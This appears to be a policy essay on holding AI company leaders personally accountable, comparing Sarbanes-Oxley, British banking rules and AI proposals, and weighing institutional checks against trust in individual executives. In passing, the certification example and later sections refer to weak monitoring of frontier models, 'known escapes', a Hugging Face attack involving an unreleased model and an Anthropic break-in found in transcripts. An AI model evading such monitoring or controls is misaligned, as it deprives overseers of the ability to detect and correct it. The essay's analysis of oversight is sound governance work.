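Enron and WorldCom collapsed after accounting frauds that some of their senior executives said they had not known about. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to sign each annual and quarterly report and certify that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. They must also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false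 certification is wilful.

Convictions for false certification have been rare. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was the first chief executive to face the charge. The company had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, one of whom admitted false certification. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

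The act may still have changed behaviour. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examines two ways managers can make a company's profits look better. They can adjust accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, or change the business itself, for example by cutting research to hit a quarterly target. Manipulation of estimates had been rising since the late 1980s and fell after 2002, while manipulation through business decisions increased. Executives seem to have partly switched from a method that auditors and prosecutors could challenge to one that was harmful but legal.

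It is hard to tell how much the signatures themselves contributed, because the act also reformed auditing, let the SEC recover some bonuses, and applied to all listed companies at about the same time. Two studies looked more directly at signing, using an SEC order that made executives of large companies swear to their accounts in the summer of 2002. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that share prices hardly reacted, so investors apparently learned little. Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of banks rose by about 0.3% to 0.6% when their executives signed. Banks are unusually hard for outsiders to understand, so a signature may tell investors more when they can't check much for themselves. AI developers are even harder to understand, but a small rise in share prices is weak evidence that signatures would make models safer.

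Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now has to sign such certificates. They cover everything material in the company's reports to investors, including any statements there about safety, but not its safety framework or system cards. The reports can also omit risks that wouldn't matter to investors.

### Britain's named bankers

Britain took a more direct approach after the financial crisis. The bank HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008, but by 2012 the regulator had fined only one of its executives. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or saying that decisions had been made collectively.

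The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, makes both excuses harder to use. A bank must assign every important responsibility to a named person whom regulators have already approved. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how they fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but they must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

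The most relevant case for AI is a technical failure at the bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and large numbers of people couldn't use their accounts, some for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had accepted assurances that a supplier was ready without doing enough to check them. He was fined even though he hadn't lied or wanted the system to fail. Accepting assurances that should have been tested is a common failure in AI companies too.

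There is less evidence that the regime made banks safer. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's supervisory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. But the firms had a reason to answer their own regulator favourably, and the survey had no comparison group. Public penalties have been few, which could mean that managers became more careful or that cases are hard to prove. In 2025 the government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden while keeping the principle that a named person is responsible.

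### Proposals for AI executives

Lawmakers have moved toward personal liability in AI legislation several times and mostly backed away. California's SB 1047, a more ambitious bill than SB 53, originally required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August 2024, but the governor still vetoed the bill. New York's original RAISE Act required large developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but the amended version requires only a description of internal governance. The EU's Code comes closest to the British model. Its signatories must define who oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks systemic risks, but it sets no penalty for a person who does one of these jobs badly.

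A prosecutor can sometimes pursue an executive without a special law. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, including suicides and mass shootings. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) seeks to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he took part in the decisions himself, for instance by pushing out the model GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, and a violation counts as wilful even when the defendant only should have known that the conduct was deceptive.

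The state's complaint makes its fraud claim over OpenAI's safety promises only against the company. The claims against Altman, such as negligence, concern what he allegedly did. These are probably easier to pursue against him because the state doesn't have to show that he made each promise, but it does have to connect his decisions to particular harms. In response to suits of this kind, OpenAI has said that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve it.

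The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. Under a ban, a prosecutor wouldn't need to show that a company had broken its promises, because building the system would be the offence. The difficulty would instead be defining which systems are illegal, and Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. A criminal ban would also raise the problem of many hands again, since several hundred engineers might have worked on the same illegal model.

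Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 offers a narrower model. Ofcom, the regulator, can require a technology company to name a senior manager responsible for answering the regulator's requests for information. If the company then commits an offence by withholding or falsifying the information, the manager can be prosecuted for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A similar law for AI would help outsiders verify developers' promises without requiring a judge to decide how safe a model ought to be.

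### A worked example: four signatures for the Accord

Suppose Congress required each company to name, for every layer of the Accord, a person who would sign a statement each quarter. At OpenAI, the arrangement might look like this.

| Layer | Who signs | What they certify | What they could be punished for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Greg Brockman, the president, who signed the Accord | Monitoring ran on every frontier model in training, testing or internal use, except for listed gaps. The list of known escapes is complete | Hiding a gap, or leaving a known gap open without reasonable steps to close it |
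| Internal safety team | The head of the team | The team had the access it needed. The record includes every control failure and every objection, and names anyone who overruled one | Leaving out a failure or an objection |
| External auditor | Sam Altman, the chief executive | The auditor received everything it asked for, except for listed refusals, and nobody misled it | Misleading the auditor, or hiding a refusal |
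| Board committee | The committee's chair, a director and not an executive | The committee read the unedited reports. Each serious finding has a repair date or a written reason for accepting the risk | Signing without reading, or ignoring a serious finding |

The punishment would need to depend on the degree of fault. Knowingly signing a false statement could be a crime, as it is under Sarbanes-Oxley. Failing to take reasonable steps could lead to a fine or a ban from similar jobs, as in British banking. Someone who took reasonable steps but was unlucky would not be punished.

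Suppose the statement for April to June 2026 had been due on 30 June, about three weeks before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. If the two employees' warning about weak monitoring had reached Brockman, he could have fixed the monitoring, listed the gap, or signed a statement he knew to be false. If he had listed the gap, the board committee would have learned of a problem that, on the public evidence, it may never have heard of. In reality, an executive could answer the employees by pointing to the release schedule, without having to report anything in writing to anyone else.

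The statements would also make a later investigation shorter, because investigators could see from the form that Brockman was in charge of monitoring. They would still have to establish what he knew and whether the steps he took were reasonable, and most of the argument would be about those two questions.

### Scapegoats, ignorance and caution

The head of the safety team is the obvious scapegoat, because the public would naturally blame them for a safety failure even though they might have little power over the schedule. The TSB case gives this worry some support, since regulators fined the chief information officer and apparently no other individual. Punishing people only for decisions they had the power to make would partly address the problem. In the example, the safety head answers for keeping an honest record, and whoever overruled the team answers for that decision. Regulators could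 also reject a nominee who lacked the authority to do the job, as they can in British banking.

Deliberate ignorance is harder to deal with. An executive who can go to prison for knowing about a problem has a reason to avoid finding out, and Scrushy's acquittal suggests juries may accept ignorance as a defence. The problem is worse in AI because a company chooses how hard to look for incidents. Anthropic found some of its incidents by searching millions of transcripts, and an executive worried about prosecution might prefer a smaller search. Karnofsky had a similar worry about Anthropic's old promise to pause.

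The law can instead require the signatory to find out. Sarbanes-Oxley does this by making executives certify the controls that bring them information, and Florida's consumer law does it by penalising people who should have known. A law could also protect a company that finds and promptly reports its own incident, so that searching reduces its legal risk. None of this fully removes the temptation to avoid finding out. An outside evaluator who can read the logs would probably do more, because an executive can't easily claim that a problem was impossible to find if the evaluator found it in a week.

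Personal liability might also make executives too cautious. Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010) found in *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* that, compared with British and Canadian companies, American companies reduced spending on research and equipment and held more cash after the act. The study can't isolate the effect of certification, but certification plausibly contributed. An AI executive might delay a medical tool that would save lives, or demand so much paperwork that safety staff have less time for safety work. Good candidates might also refuse the job, or take it at a developer in a country with no such rule.

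Safety commitments are meant to make executives somewhat more cautious, so evidence that they slowed down wouldn't by itself show that the law had failed. The risk of useless caution depends a lot on what executives have to certify. Brockman could reasonably certify that monitoring was switched on, because his staff can check. If the law required executives to certify that a model was safe, careful ones would refuse, and the company would have to find someone less careful to sign.

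Companies could also weaken personal penalties by paying them. American companies often cover their executives' legal costs and buy insurance against claims. British financial regulators forbid firms from paying fines that the regulators impose on individual staff, and an AI law would need a similar rule. Otherwise OpenAI's shareholders might pay for a mistake even though Altman or Brockman had signed the form.

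## Should safety depend on institutions or on individual leaders?

Penalties come after a failure, and even a strict liability law would leave most decisions with the people who run AI companies. As of December 2026, a handful of executives, such as Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic, still largely decide whether to train, release or hold back a frontier model. Society could set limits that bind whoever runs these companies, or focus on getting the right people into those jobs. It could also take some of the decisions away from companies.

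### Planning for a bad leader

The argument for institutional constraints has four premises:

1. Leaders change. They leave, or they stay and change their minds.
2. Whoever is in charge has strong incentives to build and release powerful models quickly.
3. Leaders largely judge their own conduct, and choose much of the evidence that others see.
4. Outsiders can't watch a leader closely enough to find out in time whether that leader is trustworthy.

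If all four are true, the limits should hold even under a bad leader, because nobody would know when a limit that works only under a good leader had stopped working.

The history of ChatGPT supports the second premise. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Demis Hassabis and DeepMind, describes AI companies as fairly cautious about releases before ChatGPT. OpenAI then rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Five months later Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and has warned about AI's dangers for years, told Mallaby, "This is wartime." The same people were in charge, but they now had much more to lose by waiting.

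Amodei has more or less conceded the third premise. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) quotes his remark that Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

The fourth premise is harder to prove, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a good reason to accept it. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision by circumstances that aren't obvious. An observer who sees only the decision can't tell whether Anthropic acted on principle or had no choice. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss a 16,000-word New Yorker article on whether the public can trust Altman. Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained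 by the truth*, asks whether readers would want Altman to decide alone on releasing a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Someone who accepts the four premises would say no whatever they thought of his character, and would say the same about any other chief executive.

The premises alone don't settle the question, because limits also do harm under good leaders by slowing useful work and sometimes blocking the right decision. If one leader in 20 would abuse unchecked power, a limit that stops that leader but hampers the other 19 is worth having when the harm it prevents is more than 19 times the harm of hampering one good leader. A limit on releasing models that could help someone start a pandemic probably meets that condition easily, while a rule about the format of test reports probably doesn't.

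### Knaves, angels and AI companies

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of this argument in his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. He wrote that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave" who cares only about his private interest. If citizens' only protection is their rulers' good will, he argued, they have "no security at all".

Hume found it odd that the maxim that everyone should be supposed a knave could be "true in politics" and "false in fact", and he explained it by how people behave in groups. Concern for honour restrains people who act alone, but a member of a party can count on its approval for whatever helps the party, and soon learns to ignore everyone else. And if a majority of an assembly is selfish, the whole assembly acts as if every member were.

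Hume's argument applies well to companies with a mission. An executive who would never falsify a safety test for a bonus might still cut one short because a careless rival is close behind and the staff believe the world is better off if their company wins. Colleagues who joined for the mission might well approve. Showing that the people at such a company are sincere therefore does little to answer him.

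Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim from Hume, and James Madison turned it into a method for designing institutions in *Federalist No. 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," Madison wrote. Since they aren't, "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He argued that each branch of government needs the power to resist the others, and that its members need a personal motive to use it. They should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other branches, and should not depend on those branches for their pay.

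Many existing checks on AI developers fail Madison's tests. The developer picks its auditor and often pays for the audit. In September 2026, all but one of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the company they oversaw. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company, but they choose their own successors. Madison distrusted "self-appointed authority" as a safeguard because a body that doesn't depend on the public can support an unjust cause as easily as a just one.

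Madison thought the branches of government should have as little say as possible in appointing each other's members, but he made an exception for judges. Their work requires unusual qualifications, so he wanted whatever method of selection would best find people who had them. He also expected permanent tenure to end judges' sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. AI evaluators are in a similar position, since few people can do the job. A developer's power to drop evaluators may threaten their independence more than its role in choosing them.

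Hume also gave a reason not to judge power by formal authority alone. In his day the House of Commons could have taken over the British government, and he thought it held back because many members hoped for jobs from the Crown. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had complete legal control of the company, but that control was of little use once the employees sided with Altman.

### Fewer people who can refuse

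Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (mid-2026), Amodei worries that AI will remove this check. Professional soldiers might object to an unlawful order, but a fully automated drone army might carry it out. He warns of a "surprise seizure of power" and says companies might attempt one too, since the East India Company once acted much like a state.

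The same thing could happen on a smaller scale inside an AI developer. Executives still need engineers, who can object, leak documents or resign. But AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei. When a chief executive needs fewer employees, fewer of them can stop him by refusing to cooperate. If that continues, formal limits will have to provide some of the restraint that now comes from needing employees' consent.

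OpenAI's founders argued about this in 2017, when Elon Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk in an email that it would be a bad idea to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the objection holds even if he meant it, because he could have changed his mind.

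### The case for relying on leaders

People have to interpret every rule, and they can usually rewrite it. OpenAI decided for itself that its safety framework did not cover GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic's board approved the policy that dropped the company's promise to pause. Conscientious people can make a loosely worded limit work, and even a tight one probably won't stop people who want to evade it. Boards can also be mistaken or come to think like management. On this view, relying on institutions just means relying on the character of the directors, auditors and officials who are supposed to check the chief executive, instead of the chief executive's own.

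Rules are also limited to the dangers that somebody thought of in advance. Amodei writes in a footnote that under a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that hardly matter tend to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks tend to be missing from the list. He says Anthropic has run into this several times with its own policy. The 95% looks like an illustration rather than a measurement, and he had other reasons to want a looser policy. Still, this is a common complaint about compliance work, and the problem should be worse for a technology that changes every few months. Some incidents also end too quickly for a committee to respond. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days, so a board that meets every quarter could not have stopped it.

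A founder who controls a company can also disappoint its investors without being removed. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument to Vox in April 2018, when he said Facebook was "not at the whims of short-term shareholders". Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a better example, and one from AI, because the company feared losing billions of dollars. A chief executive who expected to be fired after one bad quarter might have accepted them.

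Leaders can also influence other companies by example. Amodei writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own strategy, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job. If it works as he describes, it can spread good practice without waiting for a law.

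Hume's critics add that conscience restrains people more than his maxim allows. The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?* points out that people in rich countries could often get away with dishonesty, but most don't take advantage. Conscience matters a great deal in AI because developers have many private opportunities to cheat, and no outsider can check every decision about which transcripts to search or which experiment to leave out of a report.

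Some people conclude that choosing trustworthy leaders matters most while institutions are weak. Institutions are weak in the United States, since no federal law requires developers to have their models tested and the Accord has no penalties. Congress may need years to pass a law, but an engineer with two job offers can choose to join the more careful company this week. Investors and customers have similar choices.

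That is good advice for the engineer, but it has problems as a plan for society. The engineer has to know which leader is trustworthy, and under the fourth premise, the engineer can't know this. The shares that let Zuckerberg ignore investors who want quick profits also let him ignore investors who want more caution. Someone also has to choose the good leader, and replace that person if the choice turns out badly. The heads of the AI companies were mostly founders who in effect chose themselves, and replacing one of them is a job for a board, which is an institution.

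Good character doesn't guarantee good judgement. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate", a criticism that doesn't require doubting Amodei's good intentions. If he is right, a more sincere leader with the same beliefs would make the same mistakes.

### What leaders say about their own power

Several of these leaders have said that nobody should have to trust them. Their companies' structures show how far each has acted on this.

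Sam Altman told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023 that no one person should be trusted with this technology, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him five months later, but he was back within five days. In April 2026, after someone reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house, he wrote that AI has "a real 'ring of power' dynamic" that makes people do crazy things (PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*). His proposed solution was to "work within the democratic process", however messy and slow. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* calls this a good instinct, but points out that OpenAI had lobbied against California's SB 1047. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says the company does not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals".

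Altman has less formal power than most of his rivals. He has no controlling block of shares, the nonprofit can replace the directors who employ him, and its safety committee can halt a release that he has approved. But the most important of these checks has looked much weaker since 2023, when staff revolted after the directors removed him. Directors who tried again would have to expect another revolt. Some of the restraint also depends on Altman himself. In September 2026 he said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu). Private investors also want returns, so the delay removes only part of the financial pressure.

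The clearest statement of principle comes from Dario Amodei, who wrote in mid-2026 that AI will soon be so capable that it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He offered Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example of the checks companies need. He has accepted real limits. The trust elects four of the seven directors, outside evaluators work in Anthropic's offices, and he has asked for a law that could block Anthropic's models. But when Anthropic went public in November, its founders took enough voting power to outvote the public shareholders, and they can apparently overrule the trust if the employees agree.

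In the same month Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise relies on character, because he set no threshold and named nobody else to judge when to stop. Hume warned that no fixed amount of power suits every king or minister, because some are much more ambitious and capable than others. The founders' share may be harmless, or even useful, while all seven are as careful as Amodei says they are, but it would give them the same votes if they stopped being careful.

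Demis Hassabis has the least formal power of the group. DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, then tried for years to win back some legal independence and failed. The *Book review* says Mustafa Suleyman, one of those founders, was the keenest to make Google accept an ethics and safety board. Hassabis told an interviewer in February 2025 that AI becomes harder to keep safe as its development becomes more of a race (Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025)). That same month, Google revised its safety framework so that its protections depended partly on what its competitors did. By July 2026, Hassabis wanted an outside body that could coordinate a slowdown across the whole industry.

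Elon Musk wrote on X in January 2024 that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, his car company, before he would make it a leader in AI. He said that would be "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". By that standard, he has too much control over SpaceX, which now owns xAI, because he holds a majority of the votes there.

Most of these leaders are more willing to call for new checks on the whole industry than to give up powers they already have. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since industry-wide checks also bind their rivals, while a leader who gives up power alone may lose to someone worse. But a call for regulation is fairly weak evidence of good character, because leaders give up much less under regulation than they would by acting alone.

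### The case for public authority

The third position is that neither a chief executive nor the company's own board should make the final decisions on safety, because neither answers to the people who would bear the risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, which Karpf won't say of Altman or Musk. He still doesn't want Amodei setting the pace of AI, because he thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He compares evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He also expects pay to undermine them, because an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside will eventually apply for one of those engineering jobs.

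Tillipman prefers Congress and the courts to military contracts, which fits this position. Statutes are debated in public, bind everyone and last longer than a contract between two parties.

Amodei and Hassabis both accept that governments should have a role, but disagree about who should hold the authority.

| | Amodei's proposal | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under a federal regulator |
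| Who tests models | A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects | A standards body that the industry funds, with a mostly independent board |
| Power to block a model | The government has it from the start | Testing is voluntary at first. Later, models would have to pass before release in the United States |
| Protection against abuse | Only four kinds of risk count, with safeguards against political favouritism | Technical experts on the board, alongside industry, government and open-source representatives |

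Hassabis set out his plan in July 2026 (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). It would probably attract better experts and start sooner, since it doesn't have to wait for Congress. But it is more exposed to Karpf's objection, because the companies would pay for the body that judges them. That body would examine models up to 30 days before release, which could leave a gap for unreleased models like the OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack. The first version of Amodei's plan had a similar gap, but by November he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well.

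The main objection to all such plans is that governments abuse power too, and a federal court has already ruled that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its speech. It is at least as worrying that the Trump administration used an export-control order in June 2026 to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules to follow. OpenAI then agreed to restrict its next model to government-vetted partners, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Axios reports that Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

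Governments may also lack the knowledge to use such power well. Amodei worries that regulators often don't have the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits, and that the effects of a new technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to control them easily. Both are good reasons to write laws that can change and to put outside experts where they can see how developers work. They are weaker reasons to leave the decision with the company, which has better information but also a large financial interest in deciding one way.

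The view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, seems the most sensible. Lifland expects contested judgement calls under any procedure because the science of assessing AI risks is so immature. He supports letting the government block models, despite seeing "many huge problems" with it, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the dangers of their own work for the public.

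Madison was writing about how to make a government "control itself", and his argument applies to governments as much as to companies. An official who can freeze a model at will is another powerful individual whom everyone has to trust. Having Congress set the standard, an agency apply it and a court able to overturn the result gives a company some protection against an official with a grudge, and the public some protection against an official who is too friendly with the company.

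### One choice: delay while rivals continue

Suppose a developer is eight weeks ahead of its nearest American rival. Its new model behaves strangely in tests, and the safety staff want twelve weeks to study it, but the rival won't wait.

A chief executive could order the twelve-week delay that afternoon. The rival would then finish a similar model in week 8, so the world would go eight weeks without such a model instead of twelve, and the developer would be four weeks behind when the delay ended. That is still a clear gain if the rival is careful, but with a careless rival, the first model of this kind on the market may be more dangerous than the one the developer held back. The delay also depends on the chief executive being willing to accept the loss, and a different person in the job might not be.

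A strong board could order the same delay and keep it in place even if the chief executive had second thoughts in week 5. But the board has no more power over the rival than the chief executive does, so the world would still get eight weeks.

A public authority could make both companies wait the full twelve weeks, so neither would fall behind the other. The companies can't easily arrange this themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Foreign developers would still be a concern. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is six months, a twelve-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

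The authority could also handle the case badly. It might take five weeks to decide while the company was already using the model internally, or it might stop only the developer that the president dislikes. Stopping only that developer would be worse than doing nothing if the favoured company was the careless one.

Amodei's decision to postpone Anthropic's next training run gives some idea of how much one leader can achieve. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland says that in the AI Futures Project's model, it postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continued, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both assessments could be right, since a delay can set one company back substantially and still make very little difference to the world.

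In the same essay, Amodei says that Anthropic will, as a voluntary experiment, wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later models. He wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's median forecasts, which are very uncertain, are that the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it continued as that research sped up, and that the legal wait would postpone it by about two months. The gap suggests that Amodei thinks a much longer delay is necessary than he is willing to adopt alone.

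The right decision-maker depends on how long a delay is needed. A determined chief executive can manage a few weeks, but a few months would probably take a national authority, because a company that waited that long alone would lose its lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which is far longer than the American lead over China and so would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China, and would resume slowly only if the talks failed. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In September he had written that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

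Much of the disagreement about who should decide is about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. People who think a few weeks of careful work before each model will be enough can reasonably rely heavily on finding careful leaders. But no chief executive could hold back the industry for a decade, so people who expect the problem to take that long can't rely on leaders that much. They also have to consider Hassabis's point in 2025 that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them. He was speaking at a summit in Paris where the United States and Britain had just refused to sign a fairly weak statement on AI safety.

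### Combining character and structure

The discovery of Anthropic's January break-in shows how institutions and individuals can help each other. Without METR's request for files, the company's staff might never have noticed the transcripts their first search had missed, and less honest staff could have kept quiet about them.

Institutions can also make it easier for a leader to behave well. A chief executive who wants to delay a model has to persuade investors, impatient colleagues and perhaps a lender. That is much easier if the law requires the same delay of every competitor. Without such a law, the most scrupulous leaders are at the greatest disadvantage, and over time less scrupulous people may replace them or overtake their companies.

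A leader's good character doesn't constrain rival developers, and a successor may not share it. It also doesn't correct a leader who is sincerely wrong, and may make correction harder because people are slow to challenge someone they admire. But institutions can't make people volunteer worries that nobody thought to ask about, and a law can punish a lie only if somebody discovers it. So while developers hold most of the evidence, everyone else depends to some extent on their honesty.

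One practical compromise is to give individuals more power to stop work than to continue it. The chief executive, the head of safety or the board's safety committee could each halt a training run or a release alone, but restarting it would require all three to agree. This would let a careful leader act quickly on a hunch while preventing a reckless one from restarting work without persuading the other two. OpenAI's safety committee already has a veto over releases.

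Some delays would be pointless, and a head of safety could misuse the veto to win an unrelated argument. It would help if a halt by one person lapsed after, say, 14 days unless a second person endorsed it. Who appoints the head of safety would also matter, because if the chief executive can replace that person immediately, the chief executive controls one of the three vetoes.
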